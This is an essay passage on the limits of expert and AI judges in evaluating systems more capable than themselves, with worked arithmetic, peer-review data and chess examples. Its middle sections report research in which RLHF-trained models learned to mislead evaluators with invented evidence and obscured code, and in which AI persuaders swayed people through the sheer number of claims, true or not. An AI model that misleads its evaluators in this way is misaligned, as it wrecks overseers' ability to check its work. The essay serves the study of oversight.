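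The compression does make close comparisons less reliable. Suppose a perfect system and one that makes five errors answer the same 100 questions. Their answers differ on only those five, and the weaker system scores higher if the judge is wrong about at least three of them. This happens about 6% of the time, whereas it would never happen with an error-free answer key.

Shared errors do more damage. A copy of the judge is right 80% of the time and scores 100%, which is 20 points more than the perfect system. In general, let $w$ be the proportion of questions that the judge and the system both get wrong. They both get a proportion $s+0.8-1+w$ right, so adding the two kinds of agreement gives a score of

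$$s-0.2+2w.$$

A perfect system always scores 80%, because it has no errors for the judge to share. An imperfect one scores more than that if $2w>1-s$, in other words if the judge shares more than half of its errors. This condition is the same for any judge, however accurate. Here is how it works out for the judge who is right 80% of the time:

| System | Right answers out of 100 | Errors that the judge shares | Score |
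|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | None to share | 80 |
| As good as the judge, independent errors | 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 |
| Copy of the judge | 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 |
| Worse than the judge, mostly shared errors | 70 | 18 of 30 | 86 |

The last system is worse than the judge and much worse than the perfect system, but it beats the perfect system by six points.

A system's errors can coincide with the judge's even if it doesn't copy the judge, because some questions are harder than others. If the judge knows the answers to 60 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the other 40, the judge will get about 20 of those 40 right. One system knows the same 60 answers and makes its own guesses at the rest, while another gets all 100 right. Both agree with the judge on the 60 easy questions and on about 20 of the hard ones, because any answer agrees with a coin flip half the time. Both systems therefore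 score about 80, although the first is only as good as the judge and the second is perfect.

In its simplest form, the judge's ceiling means that a judge can rank systems that make mistakes on easy questions, as grandmasters could have ranked chess programs in 1970, but cannot distinguish systems that differ only on hard ones. If experts share a misconception about the hard questions, so that the judge does worse than chance on them, the better system will get the lower score.

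A judge's grades are informative only if the judge does better than chance on the questions that separate a good system from a better one. Manheim concludes that the grandmasters' grades would eventually have meant nothing, but this doesn't follow from the programs' being stronger than the grandmasters unless grandmasters also couldn't tell which move was better when a strong program and a much stronger one chose differently. That seems plausible for today's programs and less so for those of the late 1990s, which were about as good as the best humans.

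The example also supports Burden's recommendation that evaluators consider how demanding each question is and not just report the proportion that a system gets right. A reader cannot tell from a single score of 80 that the judge knows nothing about the 40 hard questions. Evaluators may not know which questions are hard, but disagreement among the experts is one sign.

Training affects how many errors a system shares with its judges. Manheim notes that developers often train specialised systems on examples that human experts have labelled. Such a system can become better than most people, but where the experts are consistently wrong, it is likely to be wrong too. If the same experts then mark its answers, they will approve the wrong ones they agree with.

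AlphaGo started similarly, with one of its two neural networks learning from strong players' games to predict where a human would move. It then played thousands of games against versions of itself. Dean explains that Go's single reward is the win or loss at the end. This second stage therefore gave AlphaGo no credit for agreeing with people. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, and after three days of training it beat an older version by 100 games to none. If experts had marked the two programs by how closely the programs' moves matched their own, they would probably have underestimated the difference in strength, and might even have preferred the older one.

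### Judges who listen to reasons

One reply is that judges do more than compare answers with their own. They read the reasons, look for the purpose of a surprising answer and sometimes change their minds. Fan Hui would have played elsewhere when AlphaGo played move 37, but he looked for the move's purpose and found it. A judge can learn enough from an answer in this way to see that it is right.

This is true, but it doesn't automatically make the judge more reliable, because a judge who can learn from a right answer can also be talked into a wrong one. Take the same judge again, with independent errors. Suppose that, after hearing the reasons, the judge accepts a fraction $t$ of the right answers that comparison alone would have led the judge to reject. The judge also accepts a fraction $m$ of the wrong answers that comparison alone would have caught. The approval rates are then $0.8+0.2t$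 for right answers and $0.2+0.8m$ for wrong ones, and the difference between them is

$$0.6+0.2t-0.8m.$$

Without reasons the difference is 0.6. The judge starts out right four times as often as wrong, so has four times as many correct opinions to lose as wrong ones to fix. Listening therefore helps only if $t$ is more than four times as large as $m$.

For example, if $t$ is 50% and $m$ is 5%, the difference rises to 0.66 and the judge becomes slightly more useful. If $t$ is 50% and $m$ is 20%, the difference falls to 0.54. In the second case the judge would do better to ignore the reasons, even though they are more than twice as persuasive for right answers as for wrong ones.

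Reasons help most when the judge can check them. A wrong proof in a form that a computer can verify will convince nobody who runs the verifier, so $m$ is practically zero and even a small $t$ is an improvement. The purpose of a Go move is harder to check, but an expert can play through the likely replies. Manheim's example of the invisible cancer is at the other extreme. The system may be responding to a pattern that radiologists have never learned to see. If so, they can't confirm its explanation by looking harder at the scan, and can only decide whether to trust it.

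Experts can also learn over time to recognise better answers than they could before. After losing to AlphaGo, Fan Hui said that playing it had made him a better player, and *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* reports that his world ranking rose from 633 to around 300. But he was also working with the AlphaGo team and had a good reason to practise, so it's hard to say how much he learned from the program's moves.

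Go offers a larger test, because anyone has been able to use superhuman Go programs, and software for exploring their choices, since 2017. Shin and colleagues (2023) concluded that human experts now make better decisions than they did before. TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player who regularly uses AI to practise and review games, disagrees in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), and thinks that Shin and colleagues' own data suggest a minimal effect on how well people play.

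If this is right, it counts against the reply, since Go players had access for years to better answers than their own and to good tools for studying them. But the dispute is about how well people play, and their recognition could have improved much more than their play. A player may learn to see the point of a program's moves without learning to find such moves in a game.

Unlike many judges, Go players also know that the program's moves are worth studying, because the program wins. When it plays a move that makes no sense to them, they have good reason to assume that they are missing something. A doctor who sees an AI system recommend an unfamiliar treatment doesn't know whether it is better than the usual one or a mistake. The reply is right that experts can come to recognise answers better than their own, but Go players could do so partly because they had already seen the program win.

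The essay *Measuring ASI* (artificial superintelligence, an AI far smarter than people) proposes a recognition test that avoids this problem. An AI system has to write an exam that human experts can't answer, even with computers and other AI models, but whose answers they can easily understand and verify once they see them. A solution to an unsolved problem in mathematics, with its proof, would qualify. Manheim makes a similar exception for mathematics, where he thinks we would probably notice if a system could rigorously prove things that humans cannot.

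In early 2026 the essay's writer tried this on two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini said that it had a 20-word sentence in mind and asked people to work it out from the first letter of every word and some totals, including the sentence's Scrabble score. Claude listed ten words that supposedly followed a secret rule, but the first word broke the rule Claude then stated. Neither attempt showed much. Anyone can set an impossible question by hiding something, such as the factors of a very large number. The writer therefore added the condition that the system must be able to solve its own exam without the answer key.

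With that condition, a pass would show that the system could do something experts can't, and the experts could confirm it themselves. We would learn much less from a failure, because the exam tests for ability above the human level only where people can recognise it. A system could be far better than any doctor at choosing treatments and still be unable to prove this to doctors in a way they could easily check.

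### Can people recognise cleverer people?

People may get the idea of a ceiling more naturally from meeting someone cleverer than from marking answers. In *The Level Above Mine*, Yudkowsky recalls lending a friend, Mike Li, a book on probability theory by E. T. Jaynes. Li read some of it and said Jaynes was like a thousand-year-old vampire. In fantasy fiction, vampires become more powerful as they age. Yudkowsky asked whether Li got the same sense from him, and Li said no.

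Yudkowsky describes a person who earnestly told him that he was really bright and "ought to go to college". This person could see that he was clever but apparently not how clever. Yudkowsky suggests that people more than about one standard deviation above you (15 points on the usual IQ scale) may start to blur together, but he calls the figure "a cool-sounding wild guess".

Not all the anecdotes support the rule. If Jaynes and Yudkowsky were both far above Li, Li should not have been able to tell them apart, but he did so at once. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign of Li's ability, and he may be right. Another acquaintance, Marcello Herreshoff, named the mathematician John Conway as someone who seemed substantially more intelligent than Yudkowsky, and began to explain a problem he had worked on with Conway.

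A simpler explanation is that Li and Herreshoff had seen the mathematicians at work, while the person who recommended college may only have had a conversation. How much judges can recognise may depend on what they have seen as well as on how clever they are. Nobody checked whether these impressions were correct, so they are better evidence of how ability looks to other people than of how well people judge it.

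In "The good judge of intelligence", Christoph Heine and colleagues compared people's impressions of others' intelligence with test scores (described in Hedrih, 2026, *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*). The 198 participants, most of them university students, watched one-minute videos of 50 people whose intelligence the researchers had already tested. The people in the videos performed tasks such as reading a weather report aloud, explaining what "symmetry" means or acting in a short role-play. The participants rated each person's intelligence on a five-point scale and took intelligence tests themselves.

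Participants who were more intelligent, better at perceiving emotions or more satisfied with their lives judged more accurately. Gender, empathy, openness and social curiosity made no clear difference. The good judges relied on how clearly people spoke and on the vocabulary and content of what they said, which were related to the speakers' scores.

The relationships were small, however. According to RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence*, a forum post named after the paper, the correlation between a participant's intelligence and accuracy was about 0.21, and no correlation exceeded 0.23. Squaring 0.21 gives about 0.04, so differences in intelligence accounted for only around 4% of the differences in accuracy. Participants had only a minute of video to judge from, and RiotIQ expects people would judge better after a longer meeting in person.

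Researchers have found something similar for judging other people in general. Murphy and Hall (2010), in *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity*, combined 38 samples totalling 2,988 participants and found an average correlation of 0.19 between intelligence and accuracy at judging strangers. Most of this accuracy was in judging things other than intelligence, such as emotions and what somebody meant.

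A longer meeting doesn't always help much, either. In *Intelligence is an illusion*, 161 students at Oregon State University each met six others in a group for five minutes and rated their intelligence. The ratings correlated with test scores at only 0.12, which was too small to distinguish from chance. But in a speed-dating study with 729 participants, Driebe, Sidari and colleagues found that people perceived the more intelligent participants as more intelligent. Both studies are about how accurate people are on average, while Heine and colleagues asked who is more accurate. A weak result on the first question doesn't contradict a positive result on the second.

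Heine's finding fits the idea that cleverer people make better judges, but it doesn't show whether judges can recognise intelligence greater than their own. The participants judged people from a short performance, so a speaker with a clear voice and a large vocabulary could get a high rating without solving anything difficult. More importantly, clever judges could do better overall for many reasons. They might pay closer attention to the videos or know more of the speakers' words, which would help them judge the least intelligent speakers as much as the most intelligent ones.

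If there is a ceiling, a judge with an IQ of 100 should be fairly good at telling someone with an IQ of 85 from someone with an IQ of 100, but bad at telling 130 from 145. A judge with an IQ of 130 should do better at the second comparison. To test this, researchers would need judges at several known levels and enough people far above each judge, preferably with samples of those people's work on hard problems. They would also have to measure each judge's accuracy separately for people below and above the judge's own level, because a single score across all 50 people can't show the level at which that judge's accuracy drops.

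## When expert judgement is reliable and what misleads it

Judges can go wrong even about answers they could easily check. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. Kahneman and Klein (2009) report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that about half of students at universities like MIT and Harvard get it wrong, as do about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. Those who get it wrong accept the first answer that comes to mind without checking it.

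So even below the judge's ceiling, we need to know when a judge's verdicts are worth having.

### Agreeing and being right

Judges are consistent if they give the same verdict on the same answer, and their verdicts are valid if correct. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives an example of consistency without validity. Two committees that chose scientific papers by counting the references would always agree, but they wouldn't be choosing the best papers.

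A group can also be valid without being consistent. Suppose five engineers estimate that a repair will take 2, 5, 9, 14 and 20 weeks, and it takes 10. They disagree widely, but their average is exactly right.

Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality test profiles to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician by estimating how much weight they gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The models had no extra information, but they applied the same weights every time. The clinicians apparently had fairly good rules but applied them inconsistently.

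For yes-or-no verdicts, disagreement puts a limit on accuracy. If two judges disagree about a fraction $d$ of the cases, exactly one of them is wrong in each of those cases. Their average error rate is therefore at least $d/2$, and their average accuracy is at most

$$1-\frac{d}{2}.$$

Checking whether judges agree can show that they are unreliable, but not that they are reliable. Two judges who disagree about 20% of cases can't be right more than 90% of the time on average, but two judges who always agree may still both be wrong.

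Disagreement between committees isn't always bad. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if committees are going to make mistakes, it may be better if they make different ones. A kind of paper that one committee undervalues then has a chance with another.

### How judges become reliable

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about experts. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he had got to know each of them. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no validity, but the feeling didn't go away. Klein had studied a method that worked well for fire crew commanders. They usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out and changed it if they foresaw a problem.

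Kahneman and Klein eventually agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable signs of what will happen, and the judge must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

Nurses who look after newborn babies can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found signs that weren't yet in the medical literature. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share price, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasters seem to fail it too. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, experts' forecasts were no better than those of untrained people who read newspapers.

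Plenty of feedback won't make an expert's judgement reliable if the feedback is misleading. One physician in the early 20th century often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He would examine the patient's tongue with his fingers without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his predictions came true.

Whether someone is an expert also depends on the task. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that some researchers found experts impressive and others found them badly flawed because they had studied different fields. The sceptics mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while the admirers mostly studied people in static fields such as physics. As Kahneman and Klein report, Shanteau found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance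 in stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups. An auditor, for example, may be very good with unpaid bills but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

Experts can't always tell which of their judgments are good. Kahneman and Klein say that confidence often comes from how consistent the information is rather than how good it is, so a few weak facts that all point the same way can make someone very sure.

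The two conditions imply that people learn to recognise good answers from results. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, distinguish expertise from pure reasoning ability because expertise comes from experience and training, and requires immediate and accurate feedback. We can trust the nurse because the nurse found out whether earlier babies who looked like this one became ill. In this sense, good recognition tests depend on earlier outcome tests.

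This supports the case for results, but not for replacing experts with them, since the nurse's verdict comes before the blood test, when it is most useful. It does show that we should ask for a judge's track record at the task in question before relying on the judge. It also counts against judges whose only feedback is other judges' opinions, since they may learn to agree with their colleagues without learning to be right. Even researchers who study expertise are exposed to this problem. Kahneman and Klein say that researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their peers, although they also want evidence that the peers' opinion reflects successful performance.

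### Two committees and the same papers

Peer reviewers get little feedback on whether their judgements were right. Those who reject a good paper may not find out for years, if ever. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how consistent its reviewers are. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the programme, gave about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 without telling the committees that some papers were duplicated (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

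| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Expected disagreement from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | 50.6% |

The random figure for 2021 comes from the committees' average acceptance rate, which was 22.7%. Two committees accepting papers at random with that probability would disagree on $2\times0.227\times0.773$ of them, or 35.1%. The real committees disagreed somewhat less often.

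The disagreement rate of 23% is low partly because most papers were rejected by both committees. Authors had also withdrawn 118 of the 882 papers after seeing their first reviews, and these are counted as agreements. Without them the rate would be 26.6%. The other committee would have turned down half of the accepted papers, which is the more relevant figure for an author whose paper got in.

The committees agreed even less on the best papers. One picked 29 for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. In 24 cases, every member of one committee wanted to accept a paper that every member of the other wanted to reject, so a panel's unanimity is weaker evidence of a paper's quality than it seems.

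Much of the disagreement was about borderline papers. When the organisers later asked the senior reviewers about the disagreements, they said the paper could have gone either way in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45% and preferred the other committee's in 7%. If we count near misses as agreements, the disagreement rate falls to 16%. But sometimes one committee had missed a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had found.

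Cortes and Lawrence also checked the validity of the 2014 reviewers' scores by comparing them with the papers' citation counts seven years later. Among accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones.

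I wouldn't put too much weight on the 0.05 correlation. Citations are only a proxy for quality, and the main score wasn't meant to predict them. Nearly all the accepted papers also had high scores, and correlations tend to shrink when one of the two quantities hardly varies.

Surprisingly, the reviewers' confidence predicted citations (with a correlation of 0.25) better than their quality scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, and that such papers also attract more citations. If so, the reviewers' confidence was partly a response to the writing. This is harmless if good researchers also tend to write clearly, but clarity misleads a judge who relies on it when somebody can write clearly without doing good research.

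### Comparing AI work with professional work

Developers now use expert judgement to measure how well AI systems do ordinary office work. For *GDPval*, a test from OpenAI, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own occupations, 44 in all (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers reported that the best models of the time were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work.

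*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes a recent version of the comparison in which the judge is an AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The judge receives the task, a list of marking criteria and two pieces of work, one from an AI system and one from a human expert. The researchers don't tell it which is which, and they balance the order in which the two appear. The judge picks one or declares a tie.

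The AI system's score is how often it wins or ties, so a judge who misses differences can make the system look better. Suppose the system's work is always slightly worse than the expert's. A judge who always notices will give it 0%, one who notices half the time and otherwise declares a tie will give it 50%, and one who never notices will give it 100%. Counting a tie as half a win would reduce this problem, but the judge who never notices would still give the system 50%, the score of a system as good as the expert. To interpret the result, we need to know how often the judge spots real differences.

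We can get some idea of how far experts agree about AI work from Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They asked pairs of experts to judge AI systems' answers to questions about the news, working independently from the same written standards. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

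On new answers, the experts scored 0.83 for what type of source an answer cited, 0.72 for whether the answer was politically neutral and 0.65 for which way it leaned. The last figure is just below the minimum of 0.67 that the researchers had set. The experts also scored 0.69 for whether a source was under state control, but this figure is less certain because few sources were.

By the same formula, the NeurIPS committees of 2021 scored about $1-23.0/35.1$, or 0.35. The comparison is rough, because deciding whether a source is a newspaper or a think tank is a much narrower question than deciding whether a paper deserves a place at a conference. Goldfarb and colleagues had also revised their standards until experts could apply them consistently. Still, the comparison suggests that experts can agree quite well when they know exactly what they are supposed to judge, although agreement doesn't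 show that they are right.

### Systems that learn to win approval

The people who submitted papers to NeurIPS wanted them accepted, but they had only a few chances to learn what reviewers like. An AI system can have far more. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a system's answers and train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the system to give answers that the second model rates highly. The system will become more correct if people approve of correct answers, but it will also become better at anything else that makes people approve.

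Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the second effect. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests.

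Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers went up sharply:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted approval from evaluators of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of users of a public chatbot site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
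| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these cases, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing between two options.

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. The trained model's wrong answers were harder to catch. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them.

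Before the training, the signs evaluators relied on were somewhat useful because bad answers often contradicted themselves. The training unintentionally removed the contradictions but not the errors. A judge's approval can be good evidence about ordinary answers but much weaker evidence about answers from a system that has learned what the judge approves of.

The study is limited by its small models, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had read the passages without a time limit, so the reading task shows only that hurried judges fell further behind careful ones. In the programming task, training rewarded programs for passing two easy tests that a computer ran, so a badly chosen outcome test, like human approval, can teach a system to mislead people. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true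 correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

### What persuasion does to a verdict

The models in that study became more persuasive by accident. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive current models are when persuasion is the goal. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, asked people how far they agreed with a policy, had them discuss it by text with an AI system or a human, and then asked again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had prepared the topics and could win up to £1,000.

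The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to an AI system increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won largely by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers made an AI system write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to tell when claims were false. The correlation between the share of false claims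 and the listener's feeling that the other side had made things up was only 0.05.

The study shows that people's judgements can change a lot for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. It doesn't show that an AI system can talk an expert into approving a wrong answer, because the people persuaded were online volunteers, and changing your mind about a policy isn't necessarily a mistake. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

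This matters for a recognition test because a judge who is right 80% of the time benefits from hearing reasons only if those reasons are more than four times as persuasive for right answers as for wrong ones, as in the earlier arithmetic.

Persuasion can also make a worse system score higher on the recognition test. Suppose a judge approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An unpersuasive system that is right 90% of the time will win approval for 74% of its answers, since $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. Now suppose that a persuasive system reverses half of the same judge's rejections, whether or not the answer is right. The judge will approve 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Even if it is right only 70% of the time, it will win approval for 81% of its answers, since $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.6=0.81$.

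Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, so a claim's accuracy may have little effect on how persuasive it is. This is a correlation from conversations about politics, and it may not hold for engineers discussing a bridge, for example. But anyone who lets a system argue for its own answers should probably check whether it holds in their field.

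The timing of the verdict also matters. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Most tests collect the verdict straight away, when persuasion is strongest.

### What careful testing can fix

Defenders of expert judgement can fairly say that many of these problems come from badly designed tests. Judges don't have to know who wrote an answer, and they don't have to talk to the system that produced it. Limiting the length of answers is an especially cheap precaution, since the AI systems' persuasive advantage depended so much on volume. (It has a cost, because it also limits the good reasons that a system can give.)

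However, different precautions deal with different errors. Hiding the author's name stops reputation from swaying judges, but it doesn't help them spot a wrong answer that sounds plausible. Wen and colleagues didn't tell their evaluators which answers came from the trained model, but those answers still misled the evaluators.

Written marking criteria help mainly by making judges more consistent. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared people's judgments with those of simple mechanical rules, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules did better in 63 of the studies, people did better in eight, and there was no difference in the other 65. Much of the rules' advantage came from applying the same standard every time. But if written criteria measure the wrong thing, for example by giving marks for long lists of references, every judge who uses them will make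 the same mistake.

Using several judges reduces errors that they don't share. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 89.6% of the time. But if all three find the same invented quotation convincing, the vote won't help. The judges also have to reach their verdicts separately, because a confident colleague can easily lead the others into the same mistake.

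I think criticism is the most promising of these precautions, because it gives judges something specific to check, such as whether the third step of a proof is wrong. Asking only whether a paper is good encourages them to rely on how clear and confident it seems. At NeurIPS in 2021, a second set of reviewers gave the organisers another chance to find flaws, and they rejected four papers that one committee had accepted after finding what they considered a fatal flaw.

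Critics need a reason to look for faults, though. Klein's "premortem" gives a project team one by having them imagine that their plan has failed disastrously and write down why. AI systems can also act as critics, but Wen and colleagues complained in 2024 that most studies of such help hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

Goldfarb and colleagues go further and argue that experts are irreplaceable. They say a novice who reads an AI system's medical advice may notice its tone or length, while a clinician will ask whether the system recognises an emergency. They also think companies can't credibly assess their own work. They propose interviewing experts about how they judge particular answers, turning what the experts say into written standards, and training an automated judge to apply them.

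In one experiment, an automated judge given expert guidance agreed closely with the experts about which news sources were bad, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two AI coding agents that had to invent their own standards scored 0.30 and 0.03.

This shows that a capable model doesn't automatically know what experts want. It is weaker evidence that the experts are right, because the researchers measured success by agreement with experts, and only one of the judges had the experts' standards. They acknowledge that expert consensus isn't objective truth and that a different panel might have set a different standard. Most of them also work for Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

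Their appeal to Kahneman and Klein is also debatable. They suggest that intelligence analysis and legal reasoning include important tasks that meet the conditions for expertise, but Shanteau listed intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers. Both could be true, because people in these jobs may be good at some tasks and bad at others. In that case, we need evidence about the particular task, and "experts are irreplaceable" is too general a conclusion.

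The case for expert judgement is strongest for qualities that have no other measure. We could eventually test a news source's reliability by counting how many of its reports turned out to be false. It is hard to think of a similar count for whether an answer about immigration is politically neutral, because no later event would settle it. The best judges we can get may be experts from different political camps who independently apply the same public standard. Their score would show whether the answer meets that standard, and anyone who thinks the standard is wrong would have to argue that with the panel.

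## What results in the world show about intelligence

A chess game has a definite result, unlike the question of whether an answer about immigration was politically neutral, which no later event will settle. Anyone who knows the rules can tell who won or whether the game was drawn, even if they can't explain any of the moves. So premise 4, that results do not depend on whether a judge understands the answer, is true of chess. It is less clear what the result shows about the player's intelligence, because something can reliably reach an outcome without being intelligent, as a pinball does when it reaches the hole at the bottom of the machine.

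### Predicting the result but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what a weak chess player can mean by calling Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, a better player than Mr G, an ordinary grandmaster. The weak player can predict either man's next move only by looking for the best move himself, so he would predict the same move for both. If a belief about skill were a belief about moves, he would have no basis for rating Kasparov higher.

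He does expect different results, though. He expects Kasparov to beat Mr G, and the surer he is that Kasparov is better, the more probability he gives to final positions in which Kasparov has won. The prediction is vague because there are a vast number of such positions, but a draw or a loss would still count against it. He can therefore test his belief that Kasparov is better even though he can't follow how Kasparov plays.

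In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict, before getting in, that the car will reach the airport. The visitor can make this prediction without knowing where the journey starts.

Predicting an outcome without being able to predict the steps is odd, because we often work through the steps to predict how something will end. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains this using Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. The rules of chess determine what can follow from each move, but nobody can foresee all of it. When Stockfish makes a surprising move, a weaker player learns that the position probably has possibilities he had missed. The same move from a beginner would more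 likely be a blunder.

The visitor does have to know three things about the friend: that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. An outcome test depends especially on the first. If the friend secretly wanted the visitor to stay another night, a skilful driver might miss the flight by taking a series of plausible wrong turns, and an observer who assumed the usual goal would conclude that the friend couldn't drive. Chess mostly avoids this problem because the rules state the goal and players nearly always pursue it. (A grandmaster who lets a child win is an exception.)

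### When nobody knows the goal

Yudkowsky also considers a case in which the goal is unknown. An explorer on an alien planet finds a gleaming metal machine with superconducting cables and dozens of gears that mesh perfectly. The explorer has no idea what the machine is for but feels sure that something intelligent made it.

His explanation is that the explorer can recognise solutions to smaller problems. Randomly shaped gears would hardly ever mesh, and gears that mesh are useful for transmitting force, whatever the force is for. Metal keeps its shape, which is useful to any maker whose goals last more than a moment. The explorer assumes that the maker's goals have some regularity. If they changed completely at random from moment to moment, a heap of dust would be as good a design as the gears.

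Some readers thought this came close to the old argument that living things must have had a designer because they are as intricate as watches. One pointed out that evolution has also produced meshing gears, without any intelligence. Another said that holding together doesn't show that something is well made, since a bomb is supposed to fly apart. These are fair objections. The gears are good evidence that some process selected parts that work together, but the explorer still needs to know whether an unintelligent process could have done it.

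In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggests using some of the evidence to guess the goal and the rest to test the guess. Suppose a stranger's first three car journeys all end at bakeries. You might guess that he is looking for bread. Those three journeys can't confirm the guess, because you made it to fit them. But if the next ten also end at bakeries, you have learned something about what he wants and how well he finds it.

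A guess about something's goal also has to be more useful than a simpler description. Saying that a coin wants to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always does. Observers who choose the goal after seeing the result can describe any result as a success. For example, they could flip a coin thirty times and then say that the goal was whatever sequence came up.

### Pinballs and thermostats

One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that we can't predict a pinball's bounces but know it will end up in the hole, and asked whether that made gravity a genius.

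Another replied that knowing the chances of each bounce is enough to work out that the ball will reach the bottom, but knowing the chances of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to work out that he will win, because you also have to know that he is trying to. This isn't quite right, because somebody who knew the chances of every move in every position could, in principle, calculate how often he would win. But nobody knows all those chances, and we can predict his win without knowing them.

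A better reply is to interfere with the process and see whether the result still happens. If you block the hole, the ball stops somewhere else, but a driver whose road is closed finds another way to the airport, even if this means driving away from the airport for a while. One reader pointed out that water doesn't climb a small rise to reach a longer drop on the other side.

Thermostats are harder to dismiss because they pass this test. If you set one to 20°C and open a window, the heating comes on more often and the room stays at about 20°C. You can't predict when the heating will come on without knowing the weather and how many people are in the room, but you can predict the temperature. The reader who gave this example said nothing about it was mysterious, and that Kasparov and the driver were doing the same kind of thing. All three adjust their actions to produce a result.

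The thermostat shows that predictable results from unpredictable actions aren't enough for intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition requires success in a wide range of environments, so the thermostat isn't a counterexample to it. A thermostat has one goal and can only turn the heating on or off. If the boiler breaks, a person can light a fire with nearby firewood, but a thermostat can't. Yudkowsky's own definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization", excludes the thermostat for the same reason. Results are therefore better evidence of intelligence when they come from many different situations and would be unlikely otherwise.

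### Measuring success in bits

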